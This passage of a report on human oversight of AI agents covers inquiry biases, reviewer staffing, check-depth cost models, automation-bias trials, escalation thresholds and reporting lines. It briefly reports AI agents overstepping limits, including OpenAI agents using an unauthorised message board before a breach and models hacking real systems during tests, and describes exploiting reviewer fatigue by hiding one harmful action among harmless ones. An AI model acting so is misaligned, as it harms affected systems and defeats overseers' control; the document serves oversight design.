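The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Another dispute concerns whether staff feel free to raise warnings. Shortly before Kwon's appearance in Australia, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on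 sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An outsider cannot settle who is right, but staff who fear for their jobs could stay silent even if that fear is mistaken. An assessor could therefore track whether staff escalate fewer concerns after the dismissals.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, OpenAI deserves some credit for not releasing the model, but its outward behavior cannot show which level of the company earned that credit. The White House Accord's outside auditors, who report to a board committee, could eventually produce better evidence if companies publish some of it.

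### Hindsight

People who investigate a failure know how it ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), an experiment about a city that had to decide whether to pay for flood protection. About a quarter of the participants who judged the decision in advance thought the city should pay. More than half of those who were told that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed judged the city negligent.

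The alert of 27 June 2026 is easy to pick out in hindsight. To judge the on-call staff fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had handled. Suppose a team receives 500 alerts in a quarter, two of which mark the start of a serious breach. The team stops tests in response to 25 of the alerts, including one of those two. After the other breach, investigators would find a warning that the team had failed to act on. They might overlook that the team had caught half of the serious cases and had already stopped 24 tests unnecessarily.

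Letting the test continue was more reasonable if 40 other alerts had looked just as serious and turned out to be false alarms than if only one had. But OpenAI's responders had traced this alert to agents using an unauthorised message board, which makes their decision harder to defend, even without hindsight.

Hindsight matters less for the Robodebt advice, because the lawyers said plainly in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. A reader could see that this was serious without knowing about the later debts. For a less obvious warning, an inquiry could ask outside experts to read the original documents without knowing the outcome, as suggested earlier for board minutes.

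### Selection

Failures that do a lot of harm are far more likely to lead to an inquiry than warnings that somebody handled well. Suppose 1,000 organisations each receive one serious warning about an automated system, 100 of them ignore it, and 20 of those cause enough harm for a public inquiry. The inquiries will find that review failed in all 20 cases. They would find the same if 500 organisations had ignored the warning and 20 of those had caused as much harm. Inquiries can therefore show how review breaks down, but not whether it does so 10% or 50% of the time.

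The same problem affects lessons about causes. In the Horizon case the warning stayed with the lawyers, and at OpenAI it stayed with the teams that first saw it. Most warnings in well-run organisations may also stay with the people who first receive them, because those people fix the problem themselves. An investigator would have to look at successful cases too to find out whether passing more warnings upward helps prevent failures.

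Searching old records can find cases that nobody has complained about. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had examined hundreds of millions of records and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during tests. These searches give a better idea of how often agents misbehave, but to learn how often managers handle warnings well, the companies would also have to trace what their staff did with each one.

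An organisation can do this with its own warnings. The insurer could pick ten at random from last year's log, including warnings that ended well, and have an auditor answer the five questions about each one before learning how it turned out. If managers had responded properly to eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their rate of proper responses would be about 49% to 94%. That range is wide, but unlike a collection of public inquiries, the sample would include warnings that managers dealt with before anyone was harmed.

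## Fitting the work of review to the capacity of each level

Inquiries often find that a warning reached someone who had too little time, information or authority to act on it. An organisation can check for this problem in advance by comparing the work that review requires with the hours its people have.

### Staffing arithmetic

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, the organisation sends 10% of them to frontline reviewers, and each review takes six minutes:

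2,000 × 10% × 6 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours.

A reviewer on a seven-hour day may have about five hours for reviewing, after breaks, meetings and questions from colleagues. The organisation therefore needs four reviewers, plus cover for holidays and illness. If one of the four is away and has no cover, 50 cases go unreviewed that day.

If the agent's volume doubles to 4,000 actions a day, the work of review rises to 40 hours, and the organisation has four choices.

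| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Review all 400 cases with the same staff | Three minutes per case instead of six |
| Keep six minutes per case and let the rest wait | A backlog of 1,000 cases after five days, a full week's work for the team |
| Keep six minutes per case and select fewer | Reviewers see 5% of actions instead of 10% |
| Hire four more reviewers | The same depth and coverage at twice the cost |

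The first choice can happen without anyone deciding on it, because the software still records 400 completed reviews. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites some evidence of the effects, from research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Their work resembles frontline review, although they were not reviewing AI decisions.

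A court in Los Angeles faces the same pressure. Its staff receive up to 30,000 debt cases a year in which the debt collector asks to win by default, usually because the person sued has not responded. They have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had law students check such files against detailed guidelines, which took 14.1 minutes per file. At that pace the court would need about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the researchers found six with defects serious enough for rejection, none of which the court had rejected.

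Hiring helps for a limited time if the work keeps growing. In Naito's model, work that grows by 30% a year cancels out a doubling of capacity in 2.6 years. At 15% growth, the same doubling would last about five years. Naito did not fit the model to data from any organisation. It applies to places such as patent offices, where outsiders decide how much work arrives, whereas a company can limit how many actions its own agents take.

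A more accurate agent can still take more wrong actions. If its error rate falls from 2% to 1% while its volume triples from 2,000 to 6,000 actions a day, the number of wrong actions rises from 40 to 60 a day.

The shortage also affects managers and boards. The middle manager in the claims example has three hours for 20 escalated claims. If claims double and frontline reviewers escalate the same share, the manager has four and a half minutes for each claim instead of nine. A board committee that spends 15 minutes a quarter on the claims agent would have 45 seconds for each agent if the insurer ran 20 and the committee reviewed them all in the same 15 minutes. Executives and directors cannot keep up by reading faster, so they have to choose what to review.

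### How deep a check should go

*Counting the Bandages* compares the time a check takes with the time an error costs later. In its example, a financial brief contains nine figures and each takes three minutes to look up, so a full check takes 27 minutes. An error that reaches the client costs 600 minutes. If a full check catches every error, it pays when

chance of an error × 600 minutes > 27 minutes,

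which means when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

Reviewers seldom catch every error. One who catches 60% of errors saves an average of 360 minutes per faulty brief, which raises the break-even point to 7.5%, and false alarms raise it further. Estimates of the harm an error does should also include harm to people outside the organisation. An insurer that counts only its own staff time will underestimate the harm of wrong refusals, because customers who never complain take up no staff time.

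A reviewer can also do part of a check. The paper borrows a formula from naval research on searching, in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to find something. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time needed to find one. The cheapest length of check is then

V = κ × ln(error rate ÷ threshold),

and the threshold, below which checking does not pay, is κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one). With κ at five minutes, a missed error at 600 and a repair at ten, the threshold is about 0.85%. It is lower than 4.5% because the reviewer can now stop early and because errors are quicker to find.

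| Share of outputs that are wrong | Cheapest length of check | Share still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that in this model a more accurate AI system saves checking time but just as many errors get through, until the system is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does improve quality, since halving κ would roughly halve the share of errors that get through.

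The paper tested some of these ideas on AI reviewers, not on people. The AI reviewer knew how much time checks and errors would take, and it usually checked either everything or nothing. At a true error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, and at 10% or more it always checked every line. When the researcher told it that 3% of briefs were faulty but the true rate was 30%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The shorter checks saved about 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes to later errors. People may respond differently, but an organisation that tells its reviewers an agent is 97% accurate should make sure that the figure is recent and covers the cases they handle.

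Suppose a full check of a claim takes 20 minutes and catches every error, and a wrong refusal does 600 minutes' worth of harm. The check is then worth doing when more than 3.3% of claims are wrong. That includes the product with the outdated terms, where the agent is wrong on eight claims in 50, or 16%, but not a product where it is wrong 1% of the time. Because nobody knows about the 16% at first, the insurer could fully check every claim on a product for two weeks after its terms change.

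An organisation also needs evidence before it stops checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%, it would have to audit about 67 outputs and find no errors. For the 0.85% threshold, it would need 352 outputs with no errors. The count should start again after a model update or a change in the policy terms.

### Trials of ways to improve review

Many trials have tested ways to make people check AI output more carefully. Nearly all of them studied people who judge one output at a time. Trials from before 2025 used older AI systems and are mainly of historical interest.

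**Deciding first and forced pauses.** In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait for it to appear. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion came with an explanation, but the designs that helped most were unpopular. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a trial with 373 participants in which three such methods did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that these methods can worsen automation bias.

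A newer trial suggests that the question reviewers have to answer affects how much they over-rely on AI. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a writing task and the draft it produced. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions before continuing, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both exercises and a fourth did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Doing both brought no clear benefit. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so an organisation shouldn't choose between such prompts by asking reviewers which they prefer.

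In five 2023 experiments with 731 participants in total, explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking its answer took less effort than solving the task without it. A long explanation of why a claim fails may be harder to check than the policy clause itself.

**Training and practice.** As described earlier, the Joint Research Centre's warning about discrimination made no visible difference, but practice looks more promising. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Workers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the third, when they had more experience. The study had no comparison group without practice, so other differences between the rounds may explain part of the gain.

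Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The study predates AI agents by more than two decades. Managers can't assume the same benefit from holding reviewers accountable for speed.

**AI help in finding faults.** Jain and colleagues gave workers several kinds of AI help with sentences that were difficult for their AI system. Showing workers only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When workers also saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence, they were more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. By the third round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict with its reasoning and confidence made workers less accurate.

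Showing verdicts worked better in a study by Worledge and colleagues. They gave half of 66 law students an assistant that judged each legal requirement in a debt case and linked its answer to the page with the evidence. Those students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than the students without it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to reject that students caught, of 11 | 8 | 9 |
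| Wrong amounts that students caught, of 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Cases without serious defects that students wrongly rejected | 18% | 9% |

The assistant reduced false alarms about serious defects and helped students find wrong amounts, but with it they identified only one more case that the court should have rejected. The counts are small, and students still accepted some of the assistant's mistakes.

The two studies are compatible. The legal assistant was more accurate than unaided students on every requirement, and students could check its answer by opening one page. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, chose sentences on which the AI was less accurate than people. Software could therefore show a verdict with a link to the evidence on routine cases, and only the evidence when the agent is uncertain.

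The table shows how much time each of these methods would take or save for the team that does 200 reviews a day in 20 hours. The first three times are assumptions, and the last depends on the students' time savings carrying over to this team.

| Change | Effect on the daily workload |
|---|---|
| A 30-second pause on every case | 1 hour 40 minutes more |
| A one-minute question about the agent's assumptions | 3 hours 20 minutes more |
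| Two minutes to record a decision before seeing the agent's | 6 hours 40 minutes more |
| AI help that cuts review time by 25.9% | About 5 hours less |

Recording a decision first on every case would require at least one extra reviewer. Doing it only on a sample, as suggested earlier, would take 40 minutes if the sample were one case in ten.

A middle manager who decides escalated claims could use any of these methods. The trials did not test whether deciding first would improve an executive's approval or a board discussion.

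### A workload for each level

The next table suggests a workload for the levels above frontline review, based on the claims example and the evidence in earlier sections.

| Level | Object of review | Information | Time | Power to act | Best available measure | Sign of overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle managers | Escalated claims and error patterns | Full files; refusal rates for each product beside expected rates | 9 minutes a claim; an hour a week for patterns | Stop a claim or pause the agent on one product | Hit rate on planted errors; days until they find a fault | The oldest case in the queue keeps getting older |
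| Executives | Approvals, limits and material changes | Known failures, results for each product, hours of review needed and available | Half a day per approval; an hour per material change | Refuse, cap or suspend the agent | Expected error rate compared with the actual one; a detailed trace of one decision | They renew approvals without new test results |
| Directors | The executives' control of agents | Figures for each product and an independent auditor's findings | 15 minutes a quarter, more when the auditor and management disagree | Order executives to act by a deadline | Share of the auditor's findings that a retest confirms as fixed | The same unresolved finding returns every quarter |

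The times are starting points. An executive with 40 hours a year for AI approvals can give half a day to each of about ten systems. If the company has 900 uses of AI, the executive should review the ten that could do the most harm and delegate the rest to people with written limits on what they can approve. Internal audit could then check a random ten of the delegated approvals each year to see whether staff are classing risky systems as safe.

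### Sampling and escalation thresholds

Reviewers who can't check every decision need a rule for which ones to check, and one workshop suggests they would welcome it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes how small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's known weaknesses or check borderline cases. The workshop did not compare how many errors each approach found.

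*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to compare ways of selecting cases for review in SNAP, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. One method uses a statistical score to pick the cases most likely to contain errors. Another adds AI flags that show the reviewer where to look by pointing to a specific discrepancy, such as wages that don't match a payslip. Under the main assumptions, review based on scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores and flags.

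The simulation assumed that a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. It assumed that searching one section of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The flags were also simulated, so the result needs a test with real software. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that AI cannot flag a job that the applicant never mentioned. A claims agent's own flags would have a similar gap, because reading the wrong policy terms would not itself prompt the agent to flag its decision.

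Some reviews should therefore go to randomly chosen cases that no rule selected. The team with 20 hours a day could divide its time as follows:

- 167 cases that a rule selects, at six minutes each, take about 16 hours 40 minutes.
- Ten random cases, which a reviewer decides again from the original file in 20 minutes each, take 3 hours 20 minutes.

After four weeks, the team would have examined 200 random cases. If none were wrong, the insurer could be 95% confident that the agent errs on fewer than 1.5% of the cases its rules leave out. The sample could still miss a fault in one small product, so the insurer should draw some cases from every product and more from those that changed recently.

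An escalation threshold can use the AI's confidence if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences out of 1,918 on which their AI system was least confident, and accepted its answer on the rest. Total accuracy rose from 87.7% with AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's evidence. Several people rated each sentence and the majority decided, which reduced the saving in labour. At an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, the 280 sentences took as many ratings as having one person check 80% of the full set once.

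Setting the threshold for escalation too low can overload reviewers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges perfectly up to a limit and then becomes less reliable with every further case. With a limit of 25 cases, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the software escalated everything, and 42% got through when it escalated 64% of actions. The 125 test actions were unusually risky, so 64% is not a target for other organisations. The benefit of escalating less also follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, which Turan did not measure in people. But that assumption seems reasonable, because Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue".

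Attackers can also exploit reviewers' fatigue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one harmful action behind 50 harmless ones. The harmful action got past the tired reviewer 40% of the time when the software escalated most routine actions, and never when it escalated about a quarter of them.

Organisations should decide in advance what to do when the approval queue grows too long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking each reviewer's load by level of risk and how long decisions have waited for approval. If the load exceeds capacity, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also suggests leaving some decisions to people, so that they stay engaged and keep the skills that review requires.

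### Reporting lines that bypass the managers under review

Escalation normally runs through the people whose work is in question. A manager who overlooked a fault may be reluctant to report it, and an executive who approved an agent has a reason to play down its failures. Reports about a person's review should therefore also go to someone above that person:

- Internal audit sends the results of planted-error tests on managers to the executive as well as to the managers.
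- Specialists whose objection an executive has rejected can take it to the board committee. This protects the influence that effective challenge depends on.
- The external auditor meets the board committee without executives in the room.
- Staff can report a concern confidentially. US law already requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept anonymous concerns from employees about accounting, and a company could use the same channel for AI.

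An automatic alert can help when nobody wants to deliver bad news. For example, the software could warn the middle manager when a product's refusal rate passes 8%. If the manager does not record an explanation based on actual claim files within two working days, the alert would go to the executive. If the executive does nothing for five more working days, it would go to the chair of the board committee. In the claims example, the outdated terms would have caused another 56 wrong refusals by the time the alert reached the chair, compared with 520 over a full quarter. The executive would not be overloaded, since this limit would set off an estimated three or so alarms a year by chance, as calculated earlier.

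The alert should draw on original claim records rather than the agent's summary, because levels that rely on the same source can miss the same errors. Directors also need to limit what reaches them directly. If every complaint bypassed the managers, the complaints would use up the committee's 15 minutes and make serious warnings harder to find.

The case for these lines rests mainly on failures. Simon Clarke's advice about the Horizon witness stayed with the Post Office's lawyers. A rule sending such advice to the chair would have given it to someone who could question the executives, though the board might still not have acted on it.

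### Delay and shared responsibility

More review will slow the work down, as managers may object, but much of the delay comes from waiting for a reviewer. A six-minute check can hold up a claim for a day if reviewers have no spare time, so a little slack in staffing can save customers more time than faster checks would. Review can also come after the action when mistakes cost little or are easy to reverse. An insurer can pay small claims immediately and check a sample later, since an overpayment costs it some money but doesn't leave the customer with less than they are owed.

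The cost model can also justify less review. If an agent gets one routine letter in 1,000 wrong and a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, spending six minutes checking every letter wastes nearly all of that time. The organisation could spend those hours reviewing refusals instead.

A more serious objection is that extra reviewers spread responsibility. When a frontline reviewer, a manager and an executive all sign, each may assume that another has read the file. Adding people may not improve detection either. In the experiments described earlier, searching in pairs did not stop people from missing rare targets.

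Giving each level a different task avoids some of this. The frontline reviewer checks that the claim matches the policy terms, and the manager explains any unusual pattern. The executive confirms that reviewers have enough hours for the agent's volume of decisions, and the directors check that evidence from sources independent of management supports the executive's account.

### When to limit automation

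Sometimes no arrangement of reviewers is good enough. Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how freely an AI system should act: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure (how likely someone is to try to deceive the system). He developed them for software security, but they also help to distinguish between two of a claims agent's tasks.

| Criterion | Paying a small claim | Refusing a claim |
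|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The insurer may lose a small sum | A customer may lose money the insurer owes |
| Reversibility | Overpayments are hard to recover, but a ceiling limits the loss | Easy to reverse, if somebody notices |
| Time-criticality | Fast payment helps the customer | A day's delay usually does little harm |
| Verifiability | Receipts and photographs can support a sample check | The policy document settles many cases |
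| Adversarial exposure | Fraudsters will look for weaknesses | Fraudsters gain nothing from a refusal |

The insurer could let the agent pay claims below a set amount and require a person to decide every refusal. That person would have to open the policy document to catch the outdated terms.

Automation can sometimes be allowed without a human reviewer. Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems worked without human help and found 54 of 63 planted software flaws. Automatic tests can check some of that work faster than a person could. A system that blocks a cyberattack may have to act within seconds. People then have to set its limits beforehand, keep the ability to shut it down and review its actions afterwards.

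An organisation should limit automation when a serious error could do lasting harm and neither a person nor an independent test could catch it in time. This includes cases where the evidence exists but nobody has time to read it. The executive can lower the agent's payment ceiling, remove some of its permissions or have it handle fewer decisions until review is possible again.

With four reviewers, 10% of actions selected and six minutes per case, the limit is 2,000 actions a day, even if the agent could handle 4,000. The executive should record that limit in the approval and raise it only after hiring more reviewers or after a test shows that shorter or fewer checks catch enough errors. Directors can then ask how many actions the agent took on its busiest day last quarter and compare that number with the limit.
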